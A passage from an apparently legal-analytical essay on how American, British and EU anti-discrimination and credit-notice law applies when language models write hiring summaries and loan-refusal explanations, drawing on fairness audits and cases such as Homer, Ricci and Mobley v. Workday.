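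Britain's leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). Mr Homer, a retired detective inspector, gave legal advice to police forces. His employer introduced a new pay structure whose top grade required a law degree. He was 62 and due to retire at 65, but a part-time degree would have taken him at least four years. The Court held that the rule put people of his age at a particular disadvantage and sent the case back for a tribunal to decide whether the rule was justified. Brightmine, an information service for HR managers, reports that the tribunal found it was not.

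Lady Hale explained in her judgment that the tribunal has to do the weighing itself, so it is not enough that a reasonable employer might think the rule justified. The tribunal also has to consider each of the employer's aims separately, because a degree requirement might help to recruit new lawyers without helping to keep experienced staff like Mr Homer.

The company in our example also has several aims. It wants to save managers' time, and a cheap model does that. It wants employees to know why it refused them, but a readable letter with the wrong reason does not achieve that. For this second aim, the model is not an appropriate means, let alone a necessary one.

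Two other points in *Homer* help the company. First, an employer has to justify the rule itself, not its discriminatory effect. The company will therefore try to describe its practice broadly, as using a language model to explain refusals, because that is easy to defend. The women should keep to the narrower description they needed to prove causation, which is using GPT-4o mini with this prompt. Second, the tribunal must compare the importance of the aim with the harm to the group. Lady Hale noted that Mr Homer had not lost his job or been downgraded, but had only missed some extra benefits. Women who lost accurate feedback have suffered less than women who lost a promotion, so a less important aim may outweigh the harm.

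### Cost, privacy and accuracy

Cost is a weak justification when the sums are small. At Anthropic's list prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 can write a 250-word letter for a cent or two, so letters to all 125 employees whom the company refused would cost a few dollars at most. British employers cannot justify indirect discrimination solely by the cost of avoiding it, though the Court of Appeal accepted in *Heskett* (2020) that a real need to stay within a budget can count.

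Privacy is a better argument. An organisation can run a small model on its own computers, whereas using the most faithful models usually means sending employees' details to another company. Van den Bulck and colleagues warn that this may force organisations to choose between privacy and good explanations. But not every defendant can make this argument. Our company gained no such privacy by choosing GPT-4o mini, because that model also runs on a provider's servers.

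Companies will also defend their systems as accurate. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* why accuracy could be a strong defence for decisions. If past inequality has left one group with less wealth, a model that predicts loan defaults more accurately may reject more of that group. A model that satisfies one measure of fairness, such as equal approval rates, often fails another, such as equal error rates. Banks, Charles and colleagues acknowledge that some research has found the conflict between accuracy and fairness negligible in practice.

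Explanations rarely present this dilemma when someone can check them against SHAP values. A short work history either raised or lowered the prediction, and correcting the women's letters that get this wrong doesn't make the men's letters less accurate. The company can also change the language model that writes the letters without changing the statistical model that predicts who will leave.

### Choosing a better model

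Van den Bulck and colleagues found none of their 19 faithfulness disparities in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most accurate models. These are the results for the Saudi employees:

| Model | Facts stated correctly | Direction of main inputs correct | Order of main inputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| Mistral Large | 98.0% | 92.3% | 85.0% |
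| Ministral 14B | 93.0% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.6% | 64.0% | 87.3% |

If the women propose GPT-4.1 as an alternative, the company can reply that GPT-4.1 puts the reasons in the wrong order more often than GPT-4o mini does. The company could not raise that objection to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did better than GPT-4o mini on all three measures. All these models now have successors, so both sides should test the models the company could buy today.

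Veldanda's evidence on model choice is less useful. The two texts in a pair differed in length by an average of 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 words for Llama 3.3 70B. These averages don't record which person got the longer text, and there is no baseline for random variation. They show that Qwen3 is more erratic, which is a reason to avoid it, but not that replacing it would help any particular group.

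The best model also depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gaps in reading level in Veldanda's study and accounted for 17 of the 34 coverage findings in the other study. GPT-4.1 had the smallest gaps overall in Veldanda's ranking, but it was the model that wrote less positively to boys.

### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt costs almost no money. Veldanda tested two instructions on Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the models with the largest gaps. The first was to ignore personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts, and the second was to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations.

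Both instructions reduced the average gap in his faithfulness proxy by 78–95%. The proxy measures how much a text changes when the outcome changes. The gap fell from 0.344 to about 0.02 for GPT-OSS and from 0.128 to between 0.02 and 0.03 for Qwen3.

A smaller gap might not be an improvement. Suppose Todd's proxy is 0.04 and Latoya's is 0.40, a gap of 0.36. With the new instruction, the model writes vague texts that hardly depend on the outcome, and the proxies fall to 0.02 and 0.03. The gap is now only 0.01, but both applicants get explanations that would suit an acceptance nearly as well as a rejection. Veldanda acknowledges that he cannot distinguish this from a real improvement with his data.

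The instructions did not significantly reduce the gaps in length, sentiment, hedging, reading level, word variety or specialist terms for either model. GPT-OSS's gap in the number of reasons it gave fell slightly, from 4.2 to about 3.1. Qwen3's gap in length rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words when it was told to ignore personal characteristics, though the increase was not statistically significant.

Veldanda suggests that the stylistic differences come from training, so prompts may be unable to remove them. The differences may instead be mostly random variation, and there is no reason to expect an instruction about fairness to reduce that. Either way, an employer has little evidence that such an instruction works before testing the new texts.

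### Withholding protected traits

Removing race, sex, age and health from the prompt works well against problems that those labels cause. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, this eliminated most of the coverage gaps between groups and the only sentiment gap. Mentions of poor health almost disappeared from GPT-4o mini's explanations to students, as did statements in Claude's explanations to law school applicants that their race had played no role.

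Some of the remaining differences may be legitimate. GPT-4o mini still mentioned more secondary details to older German borrowers than to younger ones, mostly because the older borrowers had longer employment and credit histories.

Withholding the traits did not fix the false reasons, since a model can misread a short work history without knowing whose it is. GPT-4o mini also invented more facts. For reasons that are unclear, the share of facts it stated correctly fell from 95.6% to 84.2% for women, and from 94.8% to 81.5% for employees aged 21–30. An employer that withheld these traits with good intentions could therefore have made its letters to women less accurate.

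Every arrangement showed a significant gap between groups except the one that combined both repairs, in which Claude or GPT-4.1 wrote the texts and the traits were withheld. Each dataset had only 100 people, so smaller gaps could remain.

Withholding traits is harder when the model reads whole résumés, because hobbies and languages can reveal them. But a model that writes letters rarely needs the applicant's name, since software can add "Dear Latoya" afterward. The employer should keep the traits in a separate file because it needs them to check for differences between groups.

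### Fixed templates and human review

A company could also replace the language model's explanations with a fixed sentence that ordinary software fills in, such as "Your [work experience] counted [in your favour]." Unless a programmer made a mistake, this template cannot change its tone for different groups or reverse the direction of a SHAP number. Neither audit tested templates, so the argument for them is based mainly on how they work. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite research in which people without technical training preferred narrative explanations to raw SHAP results, but a well-written template is also easier to read than raw numbers.

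A template that lists the three most important inputs can also fail to explain a decision. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three counted in the student's favour. The researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone with at least a 10% predicted risk of failing, so a student could do well on the most important inputs and still reach that threshold. The template would give such a student three strengths and no reason for the classes. In these cases, two of the language models presented strengths as risks. A good template would instead mention the low threshold and the largest inputs that counted against the student.

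The evidence on human review as a safeguard is discouraging. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, participants mostly followed biased recommendations. Checking letters, which the experiment did not test, may be easier, but the worst errors here sound sensible. A manager who reads that a short work history counted against an employee has no reason to object unless the SHAP numbers are shown alongside. A reviewer who sees one letter at a time also cannot notice that women get more wrong reasons than men.

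A company could check its letters for these errors automatically before sending them, and have a person correct those that fail. It could use the same check that Van den Bulck and colleagues used to score their texts. A separate language model, Grok 4.20, listed the facts, directions and rankings in each text, and software compared the list with the original data. The researchers checked 100 of Grok's lists by hand and found 94 entirely correct, with no pattern by group in the errors.

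The company should quickly correct the letters that the check stops. In the Saudi example, the check would stop a much larger share of the women's letters than of the men's. If corrections took a month, the company would have closed the gap in accuracy, but women would wait longer than men on average.

### Who must prove that an alternative exists

Under Title VII, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The women should therefore propose a specific change in writing, with test results, and keep the reply. If the company switches models promptly, the women may have no claim based on the alternative, but they can still win if the company failed to justify the old model.

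The Boston police case shows that claimants can get past this stage. After the officers made their prima facie case, the First Circuit held in 2016 that the hair test was job related. But it held that a jury could still find for the officers on their proposed alternative, which was to follow a positive hair test with a series of random urine tests.

The law is less settled on how good the alternative must be. Section 703(k) refers to the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. By then the Supreme Court had said that an alternative must also serve the employer's legitimate interests, and four justices had said in 1988 that its cost was relevant. In *Ricci*, the Court used the phrase "equally valid". New Haven argued that giving the oral exam more weight would have made three Black candidates eligible for open posts. The Court rejected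 this argument partly because nobody had shown that the new weighting would identify qualified officers equally well. Women who propose a more faithful model are in a better position than New Haven was, because they can test it on the same files.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has no stage for considering less discriminatory alternatives. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the Supreme Court said that an employer with a reasonable factor other than age does not have to show that there was no less discriminatory way to achieve its goal. An employee over 40 could therefore lose even after proving that a less discriminatory model exists.

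In the EU and Britain, the employer must show that its practice is necessary, so it must explain why a milder one would not do. A claimant should still suggest alternatives, since a tribunal is unlikely to think of an alternative such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 by itself. EU and British law also include a further step that American law lacks. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' summary of *CHEZ*, *CJEU Case C-83/14 / Judgment*, a practice can fail even if no milder one exists, when the disadvantages it causes are out of proportion to its aims. A company that could not explain refusals accurately might therefore have to stop using the model to explain them.

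### When the repair itself could be discrimination

A repair that treats people differently because of sex or race could lead to a claim of disparate treatment. If the company kept GPT-4o mini and had managers check only the women's letters, a man who received a worse letter could bring such a claim. If a law school told Claude to include an extra detail whenever it writes to a non-white applicant, a White applicant who received a worse text could do the same.

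*Ricci* makes such repairs hard for an American employer to defend. Minority candidates passed the New Haven exams at no more than about half the rate of White candidates. That disparity was enough for a prima facie case, but to justify throwing out the results, the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative existed. Correcting only women's letters is also hard to defend because the employer could correct everyone's.

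Section 703(l) of Title VII, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. A letter explaining a decision is probably not a test result. But if the model also scores applicants, the employer cannot raise one group's scores to make up for the poor explanations that group received.

Choosing a better model for everyone looks much safer. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that, before using a test or practice, employers may consider how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. The firefighters in that case complained that the city had changed the rules after seeing the results. Many had studied for months, and Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had paid a neighbour to read the books onto tape. Applicants don't prepare for rejection letters in this way, and making women's letters accurate takes nothing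 away from men.

Banks and colleagues are less confident that the courts will allow this kind of repair. They imagine an employer that finds its screening model favours White applicants, then either retrains it or replaces it with a less accurate model that has a smaller racial gap. They think a court could treat either step as racial discrimination under *Ricci*'s reasoning, because the employer acted on the racial results. They think *Callais* makes this more likely. Five weeks after that decision, the Supreme Court referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" in another voting case. Banks and colleagues do not want the law to develop this way, and they warn that it could stop organisations from correcting their own systems.

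Pauline Kim takes the opposite view in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), which Banks and colleagues cite. She argues that considering race while removing bias from a model does not classify anyone by race, since the finished model applies the same rules to everybody. Banks and colleagues also accept that courts could limit *Ricci* to its facts, in particular the city's decision to discard results after people had taken the test.

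Kim's view seems closer to *Ricci* on designing a practice before using it. The employer that Banks and colleagues imagine also gives up accuracy and changes who gets jobs, so some White applicants would be worse off. An employer that replaces GPT-4o mini with a more faithful model does neither, and it can truthfully say that it switched because the old model got the direction of more than a third of the main reasons wrong. The case is harder when two models are equally accurate and the racial gap is the only reason to prefer one. Even then, a White applicant would struggle to identify how the choice had harmed him.

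British and European law also favour repairs that apply to everyone. In *Homer*, the UK Supreme Court said that an exception to the degree rule had to cover everybody the rule harmed, and Lord Mance worried that an exception for people near retirement could discriminate against younger staff. Lady Hale gave the example of London Underground's new rosters, which some female drivers could not work because they were single parents. The employer could have solved this by making arrangements for single parents of either sex. Similarly, about 12 of the 47 men in the Saudi example had short work histories, and correcting the model's mistake would give them the right reasons too.

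## Applying the steps to hiring

Suppose the company that rejected Todd and Latoya bought a single product to screen its applicants. The product's language model handles each résumé three times, and each text creates a different risk of liability under American law:

| What the model writes | What an applicant could lose | Employer's risk | Vendor's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score out of 10, with a rationale | The interview | High | High if the score decides who advances |
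| A summary for the recruiter | The interview, if the recruiter relies on it | High if records show that reliance | Depends on how closely recruiters follow it |
| A draft of the rejection letter | Feedback, or encouragement to reapply | Low unless the letter affects later chances | Very low |

The employer chose the product and uses it to decide whom to interview, so it cannot avoid liability for the score or the summary by blaming the vendor. The vendor's liability depends on a newer theory that courts are still developing.

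### What swap tests have found

Most audits of language models in hiring have tested scores and decisions, not the accompanying text. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler and colleagues (2024) asked several models to assess applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. They changed details that suggest race or gender, such as the candidate's name. They found moderate disparities, which largely persisted when they varied the documents or the task description.

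An, Huang and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower. With a fixed cut-off score, these gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

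In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger effects when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favour of Black candidates and women, although earlier work had suggested that a simple instruction against bias was enough. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, but only someone who runs the model can do this.

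Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found nearly the opposite with embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely their meaning matches a job description. White-sounding names did better in 85.1% of their tests, and women's names in only 11.1%.

More recent results are inconclusive. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real job postings. For each posting, they created four pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or White, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The racial bias changed direction between model generations. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran specified 36 comparisons in advance across hiring, lending and medical triage. Young and Matthews report that none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

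### Why the findings disagree

Audit results depend partly on the kind of answer that researchers ask for. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the choice between ratings and rankings had effects as large as some of the demographic effects. Suppose a model always rates Todd 8.1 and Latoya 8.0. An audit of ratings shows a 0.1-point gap, and an audit that rounds to whole numbers shows none. But if the recruiter interviews only the top-ranked candidate, Todd gets the interview every time.

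How selective the model has to be also matters. A model told to accept only the top 10% of candidates has to separate good ones by small differences, which it doesn't have to do when it can recommend everyone. This may be part of why Karvonen and Marks found more bias when they used realistic prompts.

Averages can hide effects too. An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men that an audit of women alone would have missed. Other studies that Young and Matthews summarise found that hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though this depended heavily on the prompt. These studies also found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names.

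Finally, developers change how they train their models, so a finding about GPT-4o may not hold for its successors. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit, whatever its result, and has to test its own tool with the number of candidates it normally shortlists. The test is necessary even if names are removed, because Young and Matthews cite evidence from nine open-weight models that a résumé's prose can still reveal who wrote it.

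There is much less research on the summaries that recruiters read. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), links unstable hiring decisions to differences in how models' résumé summaries frame candidates with different names.

### Mobley v. Workday: when a vendor is an agent

The leading American case concerns scoring and screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

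Workday argued that discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

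She gave two examples of vendors that would not be agents. One makes a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to filter out workers over 40. The other provides the email service an employer uses to send rejections. Neither takes part in deciding whom to hire. She also described a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so without agent liability it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

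Lin allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew about its software's effects, and she held that knowledge alone does not show intent. A good swap test would give a claimant evidence that Mobley lacked.

Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that how far the agent theory extends beyond automatic rejections depends on how much the employer relies on the output. In Chang's view, a vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations, even though they are free to ignore them. This test seems sensible for summaries too. Chang would exempt a company that only publishes a model's weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen3, because employers who run the model themselves have not delegated anything to the publisher.

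A model that drafts rejection letters does more than an email service, since it may invent the reasons. But it takes no part in the decision, so its vendor is probably not an agent under Lin's reasoning.

### The age claims and the later orders

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally as a collective action, which people have to join individually. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), it covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if three things are true:

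1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. She also held that applicants seeking an order to stop the practice need to show only that they could not compete on an equal footing and intend to apply again. They do not have to show they were qualified. Claims for damages may require more.

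In July 2025 she added applicants scored or ranked by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

On 6 March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination act, as HR Dive (2026) reports. The two appeals courts that have held the opposite do not bind courts in California. Lin also dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that such a ruling decides little, because the judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

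On 22 June she allowed the rewritten claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that California's employment law can protect applicants outside California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, even if the employer is not.

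The plaintiffs allege in their disability claim that the software treats employment gaps and medical leave as signs of illness. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday disputed whether the plaintiffs had permission to add these allegations, but not whether the allegations were sufficient. Lin removed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

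Workday denies all the claims. It told Reuters that its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). But the plaintiffs can't see those tests, because a magistrate judge held in May that attorney-client privilege protects them. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Because of the privilege ruling, Maatman and colleagues advise employers to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing. The ruling also makes independent audits more useful to claimants.

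### What remains undecided about Workday

By September 2026 the plaintiffs had also asked to represent nationwide classes, with a hearing due in March 2027, as Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

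- For most of those who joined, no evidence shows that the AI features ever scored them.
- Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and its recruiters choose whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

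The lack of age data is a serious problem for a claim that depends on statistics. The comparison between employers is less damaging than it seems, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly describe rejections, whatever software the employer used. A useful comparison would cover everyone who applied to both groups of employers.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far she has decided that a vendor can be an agent, that applicants can bring age impact claims, and that California law can apply. No court has decided whether Workday acted as an agent, whether its tools disadvantage anyone, or whether it could justify any disadvantage. If the collective breaks up, its members could still pursue individual claims.

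### Kistler v. Eightfold: access to the score

Applicants usually cannot see what a hiring tool wrote about them. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began in a California state court in January 2026, are trying to change this without alleging discrimination. They say that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, using unverified information from third parties, and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success".

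They rely on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. The federal act requires employers to get an applicant's permission to use a consumer report from an outside company. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must also give that person a copy, and the person can then dispute errors. The case therefore depends largely on whether Eightfold's profiles count as consumer reports.

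Chang suggests the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations, so it is harder to call the company an agent. If the lawyers win, an applicant like Latoya might see her summary before the employer makes its final decision. She would still need other applicants' summaries to show that hers was worse because of her race or sex.

### City and state laws on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit every year and advance notice to candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability.

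This calculation does not detect unequal text. Suppose a tool scores 100 White men and 100 Black women, and 50 people in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1. The tool's summaries might mention leadership experience for 80 of the men and 60 of the women, though both groups were equally experienced, and the published audit would still show no disparity between them.

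Enforcement has also been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the state comptroller found it "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025, partly because complaints went to the wrong place. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

California's regulations, which took effect in October 2025, are more useful for claims about text. They cover automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. Their definition of an agent includes anyone who exercises a function "traditionally exercised by the employer", even through an automated system. Employers must keep for four years the data that such systems use and produce, which should include a recruiter's summaries.

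Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's HB 3773 has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring and other employment matters. It also requires them to give notice when they use AI in these matters. The law includes generative AI and lists "content" among the outputs of AI, so it clearly covers a summary. Because the ban refers to discrimination against "employees", an employer might argue that it doesn't protect applicants, but that reading would leave the words about recruitment with little effect.

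Since 1 October 2026, under Connecticut's SB 5, an employer's use of automated technology has not been a defence to a discrimination claim. According to Mills, the law covers technology whose score, ranking, classification or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A summary that calls someone a weak candidate could be such a factor, unlike a letter written after the decision. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. Duties to tell people about the tool and its data begin in October 2027.

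Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act in May 2026, before the original took effect, so older descriptions of the law can mislead. The new act, SB 26-189, appears to rely on notice, explanations of adverse decisions and human review, starting in January 2027. Mills says that it requires "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but that was the old act's standard. Employers should check the enacted text, because a duty to explain rejections would make the quality of the rejection letter much more important.

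### The same gap in a summary and in a letter

Suppose an auditor runs 200 files through the company's tool twice, once under White men's names and once under Black women's. The summaries mention leadership experience for 80% of the files under the men's names and 60% under the women's. The rejection letters show the same gap. Using different names from the same group changes the rate by only about 2 percentage points.

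In both texts, the name seems to cause the difference, which points to disparate treatment. The 20-point gap is equally well measured in each. But the recruiter reads the summary before choosing whom to interview. Suppose the company's records show that the recruiter interviews 30% of applicants whose summary mentions leadership and 10% of the others. If the mention itself causes that difference, the interview rates would be:

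White men: (0.80 × 30%) + (0.20 × 10%) = 26%

Black women: (0.60 × 30%) + (0.40 × 10%) = 22%

Of every 1,000 Black women with such files, about 40 would miss an interview because of the name. The impact ratio is 22 ÷ 26 = 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, but a disparate treatment claim does not depend on that rule.

The company could object that people whose summaries mention leadership may simply have better résumés. A test with identical files but differently worded summaries would show how much the wording matters. The wording probably has some effect, because reviewers in experiments follow a model's advice closely.

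Latoya would then have a strong claim over the summary, because it deprived her of a fair chance at an interview. The company can still argue that nobody intended this, though less convincingly once it has seen the audit. It also has no obvious business reason to leave out her leadership experience. If recruiters nearly always follow the summaries, she may be able to sue the vendor too.

The letter could not have caused her to lose the interview, because the recruiter had already rejected her. An American claim based on the letter would probably fail unless she can show that it affected a later opportunity. The vendor would have an even better defence, since its role in sending the letter resembles that of Lin's email provider.

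However, Latoya has only the letter, not the summary. If she can collect enough letters to show a pattern, or point to an outside audit of the same tool, she has a better chance of persuading a judge to order the company to hand over the summaries and the records of which ones its recruiters opened.

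## Applying the steps to lending

If Latoya had applied for a car loan instead of a job, the lender could not have explained a refusal with one vague line. American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, or tell them how to ask for the reasons. Latoya could enforce this duty without seeing anyone else's letter. The 2026 changes to Regulation B removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects but left this duty in place.

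### The adverse action notice

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out the details. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to give them.

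The reasons must be "specific". A lender cannot just write that an applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low, so a line like Latoya's, about not meeting "the current requirements", would not be specific enough. The reasons must also be the "principal" ones, meaning the main factors behind the refusal. The regulation sets no number, but according to its official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

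American law doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. European law has required much more since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A lender can meet the American standard with a short list of factors and doesn't need a language model to write it.

To get from a score to a list of reasons, a lender can follow these steps:

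1. Identify the stage at which the application failed. If an automated score rejected it, the reasons must come from the factors in that score. If a loan officer refused it after it had passed the scoring stage, they must come from what the officer reviewed.
2. Compare the applicant's result on each factor with a benchmark. The commentary accepts the average among applicants who only just passed, the average among all applicants, or any method that gives substantially similar results.
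3. List the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. If an automatic bar caused the refusal, such as a past bankruptcy, name it.

Suppose applicants who only just passed averaged 45 points for the size of the loan relative to their income and 32 for time in their job. Latoya got 20 and 28. She fell 25 points short on the first factor and 4 on the second, so the lender should certainly list the size of the loan.

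Many newer models do not award points in this way, but SHAP values can serve the same purpose because they measure each factor's effect against an average prediction. Regulation B does not mention SHAP, so a lender that uses SHAP should be ready to show that it gives similar results to the approved methods.

### The withdrawn circulars on AI

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. The first, from 2022, explained that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned lenders not to rely on the checklist in the Bureau's sample forms when the real reason was not on it. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

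The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars only interpreted duties in the Act and Regulation B, and those duties remain. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to accurately describe the factors they actually considered.

The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), points out that the Bureau did not criticize the analysis in any of the documents in its withdrawal notice, so a court may still find that analysis helpful. This seems right, because most of the 2023 circular applies the regulation's own words. But lenders can no longer assume the Bureau itself will enforce the rules this strictly.

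### When a language model reverses a reason

Suppose the New Jersey bank refuses Latoya a car loan based on its statistical model. The bank gives a language model the three factors with the largest SHAP numbers, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, and asks it to write the refusal letter. In the table, a positive number means the factor raised her predicted risk of default.

| Factor | SHAP number | Real effect | In the letter |
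|---|---|---|---|
| 72-month loan | +0.11 | Counted against her | Counted against her |
| No current account | –0.07 | Helped her | Counted against her |
| Loan size relative to income | +0.05 | Counted against her | Counted against her |
| Eight months in her job | +0.04 | Counted against her | Missing |

The language model has reversed the second factor, which is a realistic mistake. In the German loan data that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, having no current account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time.

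The letter probably breaches the notice duty, even if every other applicant's letter complies. The notice must give the reasons for the refusal, and Latoya's missing account was not one of them, because it made approval more likely. She might even open an account to improve her chances and reduce them instead. The bank might reply that its model did consider the missing account and that it doesn't have to explain how a factor affected her, but the factors it lists must still be ones that counted against her.

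The bank made another mistake before the language model wrote anything. It picked the three largest numbers, whether positive or negative, so it included a factor that helped Latoya and left out her short time in her job. Under the commentary, lenders may not leave out a principal reason.

Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors in notices, including electronic errors, but only if the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid them. A bank that never compared its letters with the SHAP numbers would struggle to use this defence, especially if the model made the same mistake every time. If Latoya wins, she can recover her actual losses, and the court can add up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

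Suppose the bank gives this false reason to 30% of the women it refuses and 10% of the men. Each recipient can complain about their own notice. The gap may also be disparate treatment if the model reverses the factor only for women. If the model reverses it for everyone without a current account, and more women than men lack one, the women can claim disparate impact under New Jersey law, though Regulation B now excludes that claim.

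The German data contained a real gap of a similar kind. GPT-4o mini tended to name the current account as the most important factor, regardless of the SHAP values. By those values, the account was the most important factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women. As a result, GPT-4o mini identified the main factor correctly for 90% of the men and 65% of the women. Regulation B does not require lenders to rank their reasons, so this error would not always breach the notice duty, but it could still lead a woman to work on the wrong problem first.

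### Language models as underwriters

A lender could also let a language model decide who gets a loan. In an early test of this, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real mortgage applications, changing only the stated race and the credit score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. The gap was 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones. On average, Black applicants needed a credit score about 52 points higher than White applicants to get the same approval rate.

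Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns. Names or cities that hinted at race also produced gaps. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

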